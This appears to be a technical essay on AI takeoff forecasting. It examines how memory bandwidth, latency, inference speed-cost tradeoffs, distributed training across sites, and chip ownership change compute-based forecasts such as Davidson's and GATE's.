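Cotra said that she spent less time on algorithmic progress than on any other main component. Her main source was the AlexNet study, which covered only six image classifiers. She and Davidson both chose a slower rate of progress than the study found because its benchmark was narrow. Later research found that measured progress varies by an order of magnitude between tasks and is faster on hard ones, where researchers have not yet found the easy improvements. AlexNet's task was easy by the standards of frontier AI. Crox's updated version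 of Davidson's model, which uses Epoch AI's measured growth rates, predicts artificial general intelligence around 2030.

Slow bandwidth cannot explain why these models predicted too little growth in usable compute, because a model that leaves out data movement should predict too much. The effect of bandwidth is also too small. In the eight-year example, the shortfall from slow bandwidth averages 0.03 OOMs a year, and with the rates from Gholami and colleagues it averages 0.07 OOMs a year over a decade, while the error in algorithmic progress was about 0.36 OOMs a year.

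FLOP/$ measures peak arithmetic, which is the same whether chips are busy or idle, so accurate FLOP/$ forecasts don't show that limited bandwidth is harmless. Epoch AI puts utilisation in AI training at 20% to 70%, depending on the model and how engineers divide the work. That range includes Cotra's one third and Dean's 40%, but it is too wide to reveal a trend. A fall from 40% to 30% over five years would lower effective compute by 0.025 OOMs a year, and the report card has no entry that would show it.

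## Is computation for running AI models interchangeable with computation for training them?

Davidson's model and GATE draw training and inference from one pool of FLOP, as if chips were equally efficient at both. But a chip generating text for a single user may reach less than 1% of its peak FLOP/s, compared with Epoch AI's estimate of 20% to 70% for training. Operators recover much of this efficiency by serving many users at once, which usually slows generation for each user. FLOP counts therefore overstate how much text AI models can generate by about four times when many slow copies share the chips, and by hundreds of times when a few copies run as fast as possible.

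### Reading a prompt and writing an answer

Pre-training teaches a model to predict the next token of text that already exists, so a chip can process thousands of tokens together. Prefill, the stage in which a model reads a user's prompt, works the same way. Each parameter needs about two FLOP per token, a multiplication and an addition. With one-byte parameters and a 1,000-token prompt, the chip does about 2,000 FLOP for each byte of parameters it loads.

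A model writes its answer, or decodes, one token at a time because each token depends on the one before. The chip rereads the parameters for every token, so for a single user it does only two FLOP per byte read.

The chip in the roofline example has a peak speed of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s and a memory bandwidth of 3 × 10¹² bytes per second. To run a model with 70 billion one-byte parameters, it reads 70 GB for each token, which limits it to about 43 tokens a second. At that rate it uses 6 × 10¹² FLOP/s, or 0.6% of its peak. A forecaster who divided the chip's peak speed by the FLOP per token would expect about 7,100 tokens a second, 167 times the rate that memory bandwidth allows.

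Batching lets the chip read the parameters once to write one token for each of many users. Serving 64 users together raises its arithmetic rate to 38% of peak, and serving 167 would raise it to 100%.

The chip also has to reread each conversation's key-value cache. Patel and Singh calculate that the cache for 4,000 tokens takes up 1.3 GB in Llama 2 70B, Meta's 70-billion-parameter model. The table adds this cache to the example but counts only arithmetic on the parameters.

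| Users | Cache per user | Data read per step | Tokens per second, each user | Tokens per second, total | Share of peak |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | 70 GB | 43 | 43 | 0.6% |
| 64 | none | 70 GB | 43 | 2,740 | 38% |
| 64 | 1.3 GB | 153 GB | 20 | 1,250 | 18% |
| 256 | 1.3 GB | 403 GB | 7 | 1,910 | 27% |

Adding users helps less and less because each one adds another 1.3 GB to read. In this example, the share of peak cannot exceed about 32%, however many users the chip serves. At 128,000 tokens, the cache grows to 42.9 GB per user and the limit falls to about 3%, even counting the arithmetic that the cache itself requires.

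Memory capacity is a further limit. An H100 has 80 GB of memory, so after loading the parameters it would have room for only seven conversations of 4,000 tokens. Operators therefore pool the memory of several chips, and the calculation must also account for the links between them.

### What speed costs

InferenceX is SemiAnalysis' public benchmark of inference systems. In one configuration described in SemiAnalysis' *InferenceX Articles*, raising the speed for each user about tenfold, from about 25 to 260 tokens per second, cut each GPU's total output about 30-fold, from about 5,900 to 200 tokens per second. The number of users each GPU could serve fell about 300-fold, because total output fell while each user received tokens ten times as fast.

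Bandwidth explains only part of this. Eight of Nvidia's B200 chips can together read 64 TB per second from memory, and GLM-5, a large open model from the Chinese company Z.ai, needs about 21 GB per token for a single user. That is enough bandwidth for about 3,000 tokens a second, but the fastest conventional result for short requests was 256. SemiAnalysis attributes the gap to latency. A GPU runs a model as thousands of small programs, one after another, and starting and synchronising them takes most of the time when each token should take a millisecond or less. According to SemiAnalysis, memory bandwidth grows two- to threefold with each GPU generation, while memory latency has not improved.

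TileRT, a program that merges all of these small programs into one, reached 494 tokens a second on eight B200s. It serves one user at a time, so generating each answer occupies all eight chips.

*Inference economics of language models* (2025) models the tradeoff between speed and cost. It combines limits on arithmetic, memory bandwidth, network bandwidth and latency, then searches for the batch size and division of work that generate text fastest at each cost per token. The result is a curve of speed against cost, whereas takeoff models use a single number for the FLOP that an AI worker needs.

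Speed matters for AI that does research because some research steps have to happen in order. Suppose that multiplying the number of AI researchers by n speeds up research by a factor of nᵖ, while making every researcher ten times faster speeds it up tenfold. On SemiAnalysis' figures, a developer gives up about 300 slow researchers for each one that is ten times faster. If p is 0.7, the 300 slow researchers make progress about five times as quickly as the fast one. The fast researcher is the better choice only if p is below about 0.4, meaning that doubling the number of researchers speeds up research by less than a third. This calculation leaves out the time researchers spend waiting for experiments, which a faster model does not shorten.

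### How developers divide their compute

Epoch AI, drawing on reporting by The Information, estimates that Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on computation for research and training in 2025 and $2.7 billion on inference. Inference therefore took about 40% of the total.

The final training runs that takeoff models forecast use only a small share of research and development compute. Epoch AI estimates that share at about 12% for MiniMax, a Chinese developer, with a range of 6% to 24%, excluding the company's video models. OpenAI's share was similar.

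Some research compute also goes to writing text. In reinforcement learning, a model writes many attempts at a problem, a grader scores them, and the developer adjusts the parameters to make successful attempts more likely. The model writes these attempts token by token, as it would for a customer, but because no customer is waiting, the developer can use large batches and accept slow writing. Epoch AI's breakdown of Anthropic's spending doesn't separate reinforcement learning from other research. If a quarter of Anthropic's research compute had gone to writing attempts, about 55% of its computation would have gone to running models, instead of 40%.

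Dylan Patel, the founder of SemiAnalysis, said in a 2026 interview that AI companies were moving compute from inference towards research and training, according to the newsletter The Signal. In September 2026, Epoch AI began publishing estimates of how five leading developers divide their compute among these three uses (*Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer*, 2026). A forecaster could use such data to set a separate utilisation rate for each.

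### The case for tracking chips separately

In 2026, some researchers in compute governance argued that forecasters should go further and model each type of chip separately, partly because a FLOP no longer represents the same amount of work on every chip. A 4-bit operation handles much less information than a 16-bit one. FuriosaAI's RNGD chip uses tensor contraction, a more general operation than matrix multiplication, which the researchers say does more computation per unit of data.

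They also argue that HBM bandwidth, the obvious second measure, fails for chips that don't use HBM. Groq's chips keep a model's parameters in on-chip memory and can read them at 150 × 10¹² bytes per second, nearly 20 times the rate of a B200. Epoch AI's estimate of total memory bandwidth leaves these chips out because it is based on HBM shipments. On-chip memory is limited in capacity, however. The Cerebras CS-3, whose processor is the size of a whole silicon wafer, can read 21 × 10¹⁵ bytes per second but holds only 44 GB, so even the 70 GB model in the example would not fit on one.

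The researchers propose a separate forecast for each chip design, based on whatever currently limits its architecture, manufacturing or use in data centres. They expect AI tools to make specialised chips quicker to design, which could add new types too quickly for a single trend line to describe.

Even among GPUs, the relative performance of two chips depends on the job. Epoch AI's Inference Performance Index assumes an agent with a stored conversation of 262,000 tokens that reads about 1,000 new ones per request. By this measure, one GB300, a chip from Nvidia's Blackwell generation, matches eight H200s, although its advantage in peak 8-bit arithmetic is much smaller. Blackwell chips supply 50% of the world's peak arithmetic capacity but about 73% of its capacity for such work, according to *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), a Russian news report on the index.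 The index estimates potential output, and the GB300 achieved about half the predicted output when Epoch AI tested it on the model Kimi K3.

IFP, a US think tank, estimated that Chinese companies using H200s instead of newer Blackwell chips would pay a premium of roughly 50% for training and one to five times for inference, depending on the workload. The number of H200s equivalent to one Blackwell chip therefore depends on what the chips are used for.

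Some chips can't be used for both training and inference. OpenAI designed its Jalapeño chip for inference, and it can't train models, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s Jalapeno chip outperformed the GB300 on power and speed*. GATE's planner can move any chip between uses each year, which would be impossible with Jalapeños. SemiAnalysis makes the related point that a company can reassign GPUs hour by hour as demand changes, while buyers of specialised chips fix the split when they place the order.

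For forecasts of a few years, though, modelling every chip design separately would probably add too many uncertain parameters to be worth the gain in accuracy. Patel and Singh cite estimates that GPUs still bring in about 80% of AI accelerator revenue, and the researchers who favour separate tracking accept that extrapolating from GPUs may not cause large errors before 2028. Distinguishing reading from writing would reduce the error in today's models more than distinguishing between chip designs. The argument for separate tracking is much stronger over Cotra's horizon of several decades.

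### How engineers fill the idle arithmetic

A defender of FLOP counts can reply that engineers try not to leave most of a chip idle. Reading prompts is limited by arithmetic, while writing answers is limited by memory bandwidth, so engineers can run the two together. With a method called chunked prefill, a chip writing answers for some users also reads prompts for others, using arithmetic capacity that would otherwise be idle.

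Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) works through an example. A rack of 72 GB200 chips runs Kimi K2.6, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot, for B users at once. Each user submits a prompt of 8,000 tokens and receives an answer of 1,000. With reading and writing overlapped, the time for the whole batch is

time in milliseconds = max(1.5B, 869 + 0.5B)

The 1.5B term is the time spent on arithmetic, mostly for processing the prompts. The 869 milliseconds are the time needed to read the model's parameters from memory 1,000 times, once for each token of the answers, and 0.5B is the time needed to read the users' caches. Memory bandwidth limits speed below 869 users, and arithmetic limits it above that. With enough users and plenty of prompts to process, FLOP are therefore again the limiting resource, as the takeoff models assume.

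Real systems fall short of this. Epoch AI fitted its calculation to 111 benchmark runs of a closely related model and found that chips achieved about 65% of their peak arithmetic speed and 30% of their peak bandwidth, with a further delay of 5 milliseconds per token. The bandwidth figure also includes the effect of time spent moving data between chips, which the calculation doesn't track separately. These corrections lowered the rack's estimated output from 640,000 to 400,000 tokens a second.

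Speculative decoding reduces the memory traffic from parameters. A small model guesses the next several tokens and the large model checks them all in one pass, so the large model reads its parameters once for several tokens. Epoch AI estimates that this triples the speed of generating tokens but raises total output only 1.6 to 2 times, because it doesn't speed up the processing of input. It stops helping once arithmetic is the limit.

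Sparse models cut both arithmetic and memory traffic. Kimi K2.6 has a trillion parameters but uses only 32 billion of them for any one token. A chip serving a single user can skip the rest, but the tokens of hundreds of users together need nearly every part of the model. The chip then reads all 500 GB at every step while doing only 3% of the arithmetic that a dense model of that size would require. A sparse model therefore needs about 31 times as many users as that dense model to keep the arithmetic units busy. Sparsity makes each token much cheaper, but it reduces the FLOP count by more than it reduces the cost.

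Operators can also split the two stages between machines, with one group of chips reading prompts and another writing answers. Nvidia's planned Rubin CPX system divides work this way, and Z.ai and the Chinese company Xiaomi already use TileRT to write answers quickly while ordinary software handles the prompts. Splitting lets a buyer choose chips with little arithmetic capacity for writing answers, so less money goes to idle capacity, but each user's cache then has to cross a network between the two groups.

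All of these methods work less well for agents that carry out long tasks. SemiAnalysis built a benchmark from real coding sessions, in which the median input was 140,000 tokens. In theory, up to 99.2% of a typical input was already cached from earlier steps, leaving about 1,000 new tokens to read. Chunked prefill then has few tokens to process on the idle arithmetic units, while the chip must still reread the whole cache for each token it writes. SemiAnalysis notes that such conversations also strain HBM capacity, so operators have to move some of the cache to slower memory.

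Epoch AI estimates that all the GB200 and GB300 chips sold by the end of 2025 could generate 20 billion tokens a second with 8,000-token prompts, 6 billion with 25,000-token prompts and 500 million with 128,000-token prompts. Much of this 40-fold drop occurs because the longest requests contain 14 times as much text as the shortest. The computation for attention, which relates each token to the ones before it, also grows with the square of the length. These estimates assume that the chips process each prompt from scratch, so they understate throughput for agents that reuse a cache.

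### How many AI workers the FLOP can run

The table compares the rate at which three systems perform arithmetic with their peak rate. It counts two FLOP per token for each parameter in use and leaves out attention. The GLM-5 row is the TileRT result. The DeepSeek-R1 row comes from MLPerf, an industry benchmark. The Decoder reports that 288 GB300s generated 2.49 million tokens a second in that test, with no speed requirement for individual users. DeepSeek-R1 is a reasoning model that uses about 37 billion parameters per token.

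| System and job | FLOP/s performed | Share of 16-bit peak | Share of 4-bit peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 on 72 GB200s, eight tokens read for each one written (estimate) | 2.3 × 10¹⁷ | 128% | 32% |
| DeepSeek-R1 on 288 GB300s, mostly writing, large batches | 1.8 × 10¹⁷ | 26% | 4% |
| GLM-5 on eight B200s, one fast conversation | 4.2 × 10¹³ | 0.2% | 0.05% |

The first row can exceed 100% because these chips do 4-bit arithmetic four times as fast as 16-bit arithmetic. GATE measures hardware by 16-bit FLOP, so its count is about right for work that is mostly reading. It overstates output about fourfold for long writing in large batches and about 500-fold for the fastest writing. Using the 4-bit speeds that chipmakers advertise would overstate output 3-fold for reading, 23-fold for long writing in large batches, and about 2,000-fold for the fastest writing.

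In GATE, the hardest task takes about 30 H100s per digital worker at peak speed. The fourfold correction raises that to about 120. Davidson estimates that the world could run ten trillion copies of a fully capable model. The same correction would reduce that to 2.5 trillion, or to 20 billion if every copy ran as fast as possible, and either number is enough to replace all human workers. At his low training requirement, where runtime compute was already short, 100 million copies would become 25 million slow ones or 200,000 fast ones.

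Dean's forecast partly avoids the problem, because he estimated the number of AI researchers from memory bandwidth. But on GPUs like those in the GLM-5 test, one copy writing 494 tokens a second occupies eight B200s, or about 20 H100e, so a million copies would need 20 million H100e. His forecast implies that the leading company will have 15 to 20 million in 2027, and he expects the copies to use only 6% of that. Specialised chips and better software would have to close this gap, a factor of roughly 15 to 20, and he also expects the copies to write faster than in the test. SemiAnalysis reports that Cerebras systems can run a dense 70-billion-parameter model at speeds that no eight-GPU server can reach, so gains of that size are possible, but only for buyers who choose such chips in advance.

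Forecasters can estimate the number of digital workers from tokens instead of FLOP. Epoch AI did this in October 2025, when it compared the tokens OpenAI's models could process each day with the number a person processes in a day of reading, thinking and writing. It estimated about 7 million digital workers, for the tasks those models could already do.

Token counts also measure growth better, because the error in FLOP counts has been shrinking as capacity for agents has grown faster than peak arithmetic. Epoch AI expects that capacity to grow more slowly from here, because moving from the H200 to the GB300 multiplied inference capacity per chip by eight, while moving from there to Nvidia's Vera Rubin generation should multiply it by about 2.2. Demand may outgrow capacity in any case, since Epoch AI finds that token use has been growing about tenfold a year, against 3.4-fold for the capacity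 to supply tokens at a fixed model size.

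## Can most of the world's AI chips be joined in one training run?

In Davidson's model, the largest run's share of the world's chips grows about threefold a year until it reaches a cap equivalent to using 30% of the chips for four months. Calculations suggest that fibre between data centres could carry the traffic for a run on that scale at well under 1% of the cost of the chips and buildings. The links inside each data centre are a more serious limit because they carry far more frequent traffic. Nobody has tested either kind of link at that scale. Divided ownership of the chips is the tighter limit for now. At the end of 2025, OpenAI used 10–15% of the world's AI compute for all its work combined.

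### What the chips exchange

In each training step, the chips process a batch of tokens, calculate the gradient (a number for each parameter that gives the direction and size of its next adjustment) and update the parameters. Epoch AI's *Data Movement Bottlenecks to Large-Scale Model Training* describes four ways to divide this work.

| Method | What each chip handles | What it exchanges | How often |
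|---|---|---|---|
| Data parallelism | Part of the batch, with its own copy of the model | Gradients | Once per step |
| Pipeline parallelism | A block of consecutive layers | Activations, the layers' intermediate results | Whenever data passes to the next block |
| Tensor parallelism | A slice of each matrix | Partial results | After every one or two matrix multiplications |
| Expert parallelism | Some of the "experts" in a sparse model, each of which processes only some tokens | Activations going to and from the experts | In every layer |

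Developers combine these methods. Falcon-180B's training run split the data 64 ways, the layers eight ways and the matrices eight ways, using 64 × 8 × 8 = 4,096 GPUs. Combining the methods reduces traffic because each method's traffic grows with its own number of splits, while the number of chips is the product of all three.

Tensor parallelism exchanges data so often that developers have mostly confined it to fast links such as NVLink. Data parallelism needs only one exchange per step, so it suits slower links between buildings or cities. According to *Agora* (2026), a paper on training over the internet, ordinary large-scale training relies on delays of a few microseconds and bandwidth of hundreds of gigabits per second between chips.

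### Bandwidth and delay

The time an exchange takes is the amount of data divided by the bandwidth, plus a delay that depends on distance and equipment. Laying more fibre raises the bandwidth but doesn't shorten the delay.

Suppose two sites each hold a copy of a trillion-parameter model and swap gradients after every step. At two bytes per number, the gradient is 2 terabytes, or 16 terabits, so sending it over a link of 1 terabit per second takes 16 seconds. The table assumes that each step takes five seconds of computing, computing stops during the exchange, and network latency is negligible.

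| Link | Bits per second | Time to send the gradient | Time spent computing, exchange every step | Time spent computing, exchange every 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Home internet upload | 6 × 10⁷ | 3 days | 0.002% | 0.2% |
| Business internet | 10¹⁰ | 27 minutes | 0.3% | 24% |
| The link in the example | 10¹² | 16 seconds | 24% | 97% |
| One large data-centre switch | 5.12 × 10¹³ | 0.3 seconds | 94% | 99.9% |

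With more than two sites, the usual method sends the gradient about twice, once to add up the contributions and once to distribute the total. That would take 32 seconds on the same link, but sites arranged in a ring can cut this to 16 seconds by sending half of the traffic in each direction.

Tensor parallelism between cities fails even with unlimited bandwidth. A model with 120 layers and two matrix multiplications per layer needs at least 480 exchanges per step, counting the forward pass and the backward pass that calculates the gradient. The delay within a server is typically 9 microseconds per exchange, which adds about 4 milliseconds per step. Light takes about 5 milliseconds to travel 1,000 km of fibre, so over that distance the exchanges would add at least 2.4 seconds.

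### Limits inside the data centre

Adding chips to a training run eventually leaves each chip with too little work per step. Under the usual scaling rule, a model with ten times as many parameters trains on ten times as much text, so it needs 100 times the arithmetic and, to finish in the same time, 100 times as many chips. If the batch size stays the same, the arithmetic in each step grows only tenfold, so each chip does a tenth as much per step.

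Smaller matrix multiplications need more data per FLOP. Multiplying two d × d matrices takes about 2d³ FLOP but moves only about 3d² numbers, so halving d halves the arithmetic per number moved. Epoch AI estimates that, with 2024 hardware and methods, a three-month run cannot use its chips efficiently beyond about 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP. The limit is lower for the H100 than for the older A100 because the H100's links and memory improved less than its arithmetic, so a forecast that counts only FLOP would show the H100 only as an improvement.

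Delay sets a harder limit, which Epoch AI calls the latency wall. A model with N parameters trains on about 20N tokens, so with a batch of B tokens it takes 20N/B steps, one after another. Each step needs at least four exchanges per layer. All the steps must fit into the training time, which gives

N ≤ (training time × B) / (80 × layers × delay per exchange)

In a three-month training run with a batch of 4 million tokens and a latency of 9 microseconds, the largest possible model with 120 layers has about 400 trillion parameters and would take about 2 × 10³¹ FLOP to train. A bandwidth shortage wastes chips, and a rich developer can make up for that by buying more, but extra chips don't reduce latency. Latency has also improved more slowly since 2017 than any other relevant measure of hardware performance.

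Erdil and Schneider-Joseph produced these figures with a model in *Data Movement Limits to Frontier Model Training* (2024). They put the start of the decline in utilisation nearer 10²⁸ FLOP, and estimate that specialised links between servers, already on sale in 2024, would raise that threshold to about 10³⁰ FLOP. Their model leaves out some traffic, such as that of the attention mechanism, and they expect real runs to do worse.

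Larger batches would relax both limits. In the formula, a batch ten times as large allows ten times as many parameters, and therefore 100 times as many FLOP. But beyond the critical batch size, adding tokens to a batch barely improves the update. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph assumed that the critical batch size rises with the cube root of model size. Epoch AI found that the faster increase reported in a study published days before Erdil and Schneider-Joseph's paper would delay the fall in utilisation until about 3 × 10³⁰ FLOP. The main uncertainty is therefore how quickly the critical batch size grows with model size.

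Grok 4's training run, the largest known in 2025, used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The lower efficiency limit of 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP is 40 times that, and training runs would reach it about two and a half years after Grok 4's at the historical growth rate of 4–5x a year. GATE's run for full automation, which needs at least 10³⁰ physical FLOP, would depend on better links or larger batches.

### How much compute sits in one place

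The largest clusters have grown quickly, though mostly no faster than the world's total. Pilz, Sanders and colleagues (2025), in *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, found that the performance of leading systems rose 2.5x a year between 2019 and early 2025. The number of chips and the performance per chip each grew 1.6x a year. The largest system at the start was Oak Ridge National Laboratory's Summit, with 27,648 chips, and the largest at the end was xAI's Colossus, with 200,000. The data cover only 10–20% of the world's AI supercomputer capacity, so some large systems may be missing.

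Epoch AI has since estimated that the record for a single site rose from 80,000 H100-equivalents in August 2024 to 760,000 in May 2026. The record doubled every seven months, or grew 3.3x a year, which matches the growth of the world's stock of AI compute, so the largest site's share of that stock has stayed roughly constant. It was about 3% in early 2025, when Colossus had 200,000 of the roughly 6.7 million H100-equivalents that companies had bought, and 2–3% at the end of that year.

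Construction plans don't suggest that the largest site's share of the world's AI compute will change much. The largest site planned for January 2028 would have 3.7 million H100-equivalents, which implies growth of about 2.7x a year from May 2026. Sales of new AI compute have been growing at nearly the same rate, 2.5x a year.

A site with about 3% of the world's chips would need to increase its share tenfold to hold 30%. Even 3% may overstate what one run can use, since Epoch AI warns that the buildings on a site may not be networked together. The world's compute is also widely scattered, with the 86 sites in Epoch AI's *AI data centers* holding about 44% of the total, an average of 0.5% each.

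This means that a large rise in the share would require joining many sites. It doesn't refute Davidson's estimate, because his threefold growth begins only after governments and companies recognize the value of AI.

### Joining distant sites

*Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) distinguishes training across one company's data centres from training that pools volunteers' computers over the internet. A company can lay its own fibre, so its links can be thousands of times faster.

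Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* works through a design for a 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP training run on 3.7 million GPUs at 23 sites in the eastern United States, joined by a 4,800 km fibre ring. The GPUs would draw 10 gigawatts and match all the AI chips in use when Epoch AI made the calculation in 2025. The model has 72 trillion parameters, so its gradient takes up 144 terabytes.

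The run lasts 100 days and processes 2,000 trillion tokens in batches of 1.1 billion, or about 1.8 million steps of 4.8 seconds each. Links of 6 petabits (6 × 10¹⁵ bits) per second between neighbouring sites carry the gradient in about 190 milliseconds, and the delay around the network adds 24 milliseconds. Even if the chips were idle during the exchange, the run would last only about five days longer.

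The network would cost about $410 million, of which $290 million is for laying fibre and the rest for switches. The data centres would cost $90 billion and the servers another $150 billion, so the network adds about 0.2% to the total. *GeoPipe* (2025), a paper on training across data centres, calls dedicated high-bandwidth networks impractical because they are expensive and much of their capacity would go unused. They probably are impractical for small projects, but a fixed cost matters less when it is spread over millions of chips.

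Epoch AI's design depends on two assumptions that could fail. The first is that engineers have solved coordination within each site, even though the run exceeds the 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP at which Epoch's earlier analysis found utilisation falling. The second is a batch size extrapolated from much smaller models. DeepSeek-V3 used at most 63 million tokens per batch. At that size, the 100-day run would need steps of 0.27 seconds, and pausing 0.22 seconds for each exchange would make the run about 80% longer. *Modeling the Impact of Fiber Latency on Compute-Communication Overlap* (2026) reports that delays over even tens to hundreds of kilometres can reduce GPU utilisation considerably. Its evidence is a simulation by Corning, which makes optical fibre and has a commercial interest in the question.

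Actual experiments have been much smaller than the design. Google divided the training of Gemini 2.5 among nearby buildings, and in May 2025 Nvidia tested a 340-billion-parameter model on two data centres 1,000 km apart. The test in *GeoPipe* joined three data centres but used only 64 chips. These results show that long-distance data parallelism works, but not how well it would work across 23 sites and millions of GPUs.

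### Exchanging data less often

Developers can also reduce the traffic. In a method called DiLoCo, each site trains its own copy of the model for many steps, and then the sites combine their accumulated changes. The first DiLoCo experiments, in 2023, went up to 500 steps between exchanges with only a small loss of quality, according to Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025). Developers can also send gradients in 8 or 4 bits per number instead of 32, or send only the largest changes. One version of DiLoCo cuts the bandwidth requirement about 100-fold by exchanging less often, using 4-bit gradients and continuing to compute during exchanges.

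The copies diverge between exchanges, so the method is not equivalent to ordinary training. Still, *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly* (2025) found that DiLoCo often produced a better model than ordinary data parallelism from the same amount of text, with less than a hundredth of the communication. Quality falls as the number of copies grows. Epoch AI calculates that going from one copy to eight reduces quality as much as dividing the training compute by 1.5, and that 10,000 copies would require about six times as many FLOP as centralised training.

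If this pattern holds, effective compute grows roughly as the number of sites to the power 0.8. Eight equal sites would do the work of about 5.3, and ten times as many sites would add 0.8 OOMs of effective compute instead of one. This penalty is much smaller than the gain from joining the sites, but the estimate for 10,000 copies is a long extrapolation from eight.

The largest training runs over the internet have so far used roughly a thousandth of the compute of a frontier run. INTELLECT-1, a 10-billion-parameter model, used 6 × 10²² FLOP, about a tenth as much as the largest of these runs. The computers training it worked independently for 100 steps at a time, or about 38 minutes, and then spent seven minutes synchronising, so they were computing 84% of the time.

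Splitting a model's layers between computers becomes easier as models grow. Making the layers ten times as wide multiplies the activations sent between computers by ten but the arithmetic by 100. Pluralis Research, which trains models this way, compressed the activations up to 100-fold and trained an 8-billion-parameter model.

Epoch AI concludes that a shortage of participants, rather than bandwidth, will probably keep training over the internet from reaching the frontier, at least this decade. Folding@home, the largest volunteer computing project so far, peaked at 2.4 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s. At that rate, it would supply about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 100 days, enough to train GPT-4 but not the largest models of 2025.

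### Power, cost and ownership

Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030* (2024) finds that delay and the bandwidth between sites would limit training runs less than power and chips would. The table gives its estimates of the largest run each would allow in 2030.

| Limit | Largest run in 2030, FLOP |
|---|---|
| Power at a single campus (1–5 gigawatts) | 10²⁸ to 3 × 10²⁹ |
| Power across a US network of sites (2–45 gigawatts) | 2 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³⁰ |
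| Chip production | 10²⁹ to 5 × 10³⁰ |
| Bandwidth between sites | 3 × 10²⁹ to 2 × 10³¹ |
| Latency wall | 3 × 10³⁰ to 10³² |

Epoch AI estimates that a training run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would be feasible by 2030, and that power would likely be the first constraint. The chip limit depends partly on the supply of high-bandwidth memory (HBM).

A developer who can join distant sites can draw power from several electricity grids. In the United States, a new grid connection of more than 200 megawatts takes over 55 months to approve. Epoch AI still expects companies to prefer single campuses while they can get enough power, because long links add points of failure and each extra site needs its own permits. At more than 10 gigawatts, it expects them to use several sites.

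The world's AI chips are divided among different owners, which networks can't change. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that about 16 million H100-equivalents were running at the end of 2025. OpenAI used about 1.7 million of them. OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the AI labs of Google and Meta together probably used less than half. Five cloud and internet companies owned 71% of the world's AI compute, according to Epoch AI, but they rented much of it to customers and used some to recommend posts and ads.

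OpenAI's compute has grown about 4x a year and the world's about 3x, so its share has been rising by about a third each year, far below Davidson's threefold. In an illustration by Epoch AI, OpenAI and Anthropic begin with 20% of the world's compute between them, keep growing a third faster than the world, and hold about 80% within five years. After that, their compute could grow only as fast as the world's. A government could concentrate chips much faster by requisitioning them or forcing companies to pool them. The chips would still be spread across hundreds of buildings, so the links between them would become the main limit.

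### Reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning needs much less communication than pre-training. Some chips generate attempts at problems, and others use the scored attempts to update the model. The generating chips occasionally need fresh copies of the parameters, but they send back only text and scores. For a trillion-parameter model, each copy is 2 terabytes, the same size as the gradient in the earlier example. A thousand attempts of 10,000 tokens each would take up about 40 megabytes.

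Generation can also continue while new parameters arrive. In asynchronous reinforcement learning, the generating chips often use a version of the model two to five updates old, so a 16-second transfer need not leave them idle. According to Epoch AI, more than 800 groups of computers spread over the internet generated attempts for training INTELLECT-2, a 32-billion-parameter model, and did four times as much computation as the machines that updated it.

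At that ratio, a site with 3% of the world's compute could do the updating while other sites with another 12% generated attempts. The run would use 15% of the world's compute, as much as the highest estimate of OpenAI's total, without splitting the updates between sites. The ratio is not typical, though. INTELLECT-2's developers deliberately shifted work towards generation by discarding groups of attempts that contained no useful training signal, and their model was far smaller than frontier models.

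Memory bandwidth limits the generating chips, just as it does when they answer customers' queries. A takeoff model that counted peak FLOP would therefore overstate how much the generating sites contribute, even if their slow links did no harm.

How much this loosens the limit on training depends on how much of the training is generating text. Epoch AI expects that a 10-gigawatt cluster would spend much of its compute on reinforcement learning and synthetic data, but it also warns that a new training method that needs more communication could give single campuses the advantage again.

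## How does predicted takeoff speed change if bandwidth falls behind?

At Davidson's growth rates, crossing his best-guess gap takes about nine years without help from AI. It would take about 11 if usable arithmetic per dollar improved half as fast as he expects, and about 13 if it stopped improving. Help from AI shortens all of these times. A takeoff driven by software alone runs on existing chips, so its speed depends on their bandwidth and hardly at all on how fast newer chips improve.

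### Four ways a FLOP count can mislead

A forecaster who counts only FLOP assumes that chips do useful work at a constant fraction of their peak speed, however many share a job. Limited bandwidth can make that assumption wrong in four ways.

The bandwidth penalty may be constant, as Cotra assumed when she set utilisation at a third. It may grow each year because arithmetic gets cheaper faster than bandwidth does. Links between chips may be too slow for a developer to use more chips in one training run, however many it owns. Or a bottleneck may suddenly disappear when a better link or a program that moves fewer bytes makes idle arithmetic usable, which is the processing overhang that Heim described.

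Davidson's simple calculation, which leaves out AI's own contribution, is enough to show how each of these changes a forecast:

takeoff time = (gap − OOMs from a rising share of the world's chips) ÷ OOMs a year from software, usable FLOP/$ and spending

Davidson's gap is four OOMs, and the rising share accounts for one. His starting rates for the other factors are 31% a year for software, about 23% for FLOP/$ (a doubling every three years) and about 22% for spending. These add up to 76% a year, or 0.33 OOMs, so the remaining three OOMs take about nine years. Davidson reports eight because he uses about 0.4 OOMs a year, which may allow for hardware progress speeding up over time.

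The times in the table are new arithmetic on those opening rates. Davidson did not publish any of these cases.

| Case | OOMs left after the share has risen | OOMs a year | Takeoff time, years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bandwidth keeps pace | 3 | 0.33 | 9.1 |
| Constant threefold penalty | 3 | 0.33 | 9.1, starting 1.4 years later |
| Usable FLOP/$ grows half as fast | 3 | 0.28 | 10.7 |
| Usable FLOP/$ stops growing | 3 | 0.23 | 13.0 |
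| Developers cannot pool more chips | 4 | 0.33 | 12.1 |
| Threefold penalty disappears during takeoff | 2.5 | 0.33 | 7.6 |

A threefold penalty is a loss of 0.48 OOMs, so it delays the start of takeoff by 1.4 years without changing its length.

A widening gap lengthens takeoff, but hardware supplies less than a third of the growth in the calculation. Software and spending keep growing even if usable FLOP/$ does not improve, so the most extreme case adds only four years.

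If developers cannot pool more chips, takeoff takes 12 years here and ten at Davidson's rounded pace of 0.4 OOMs a year. A partial failure lengthens takeoff much less. If joining ten times as many sites adds 0.8 OOMs instead of one, as the DiLoCo results suggest, takeoff takes 9.7 years. Crossing a gap of one OOM takes about a year and a half if the share of chips in the largest run can rise and three years if it can't.

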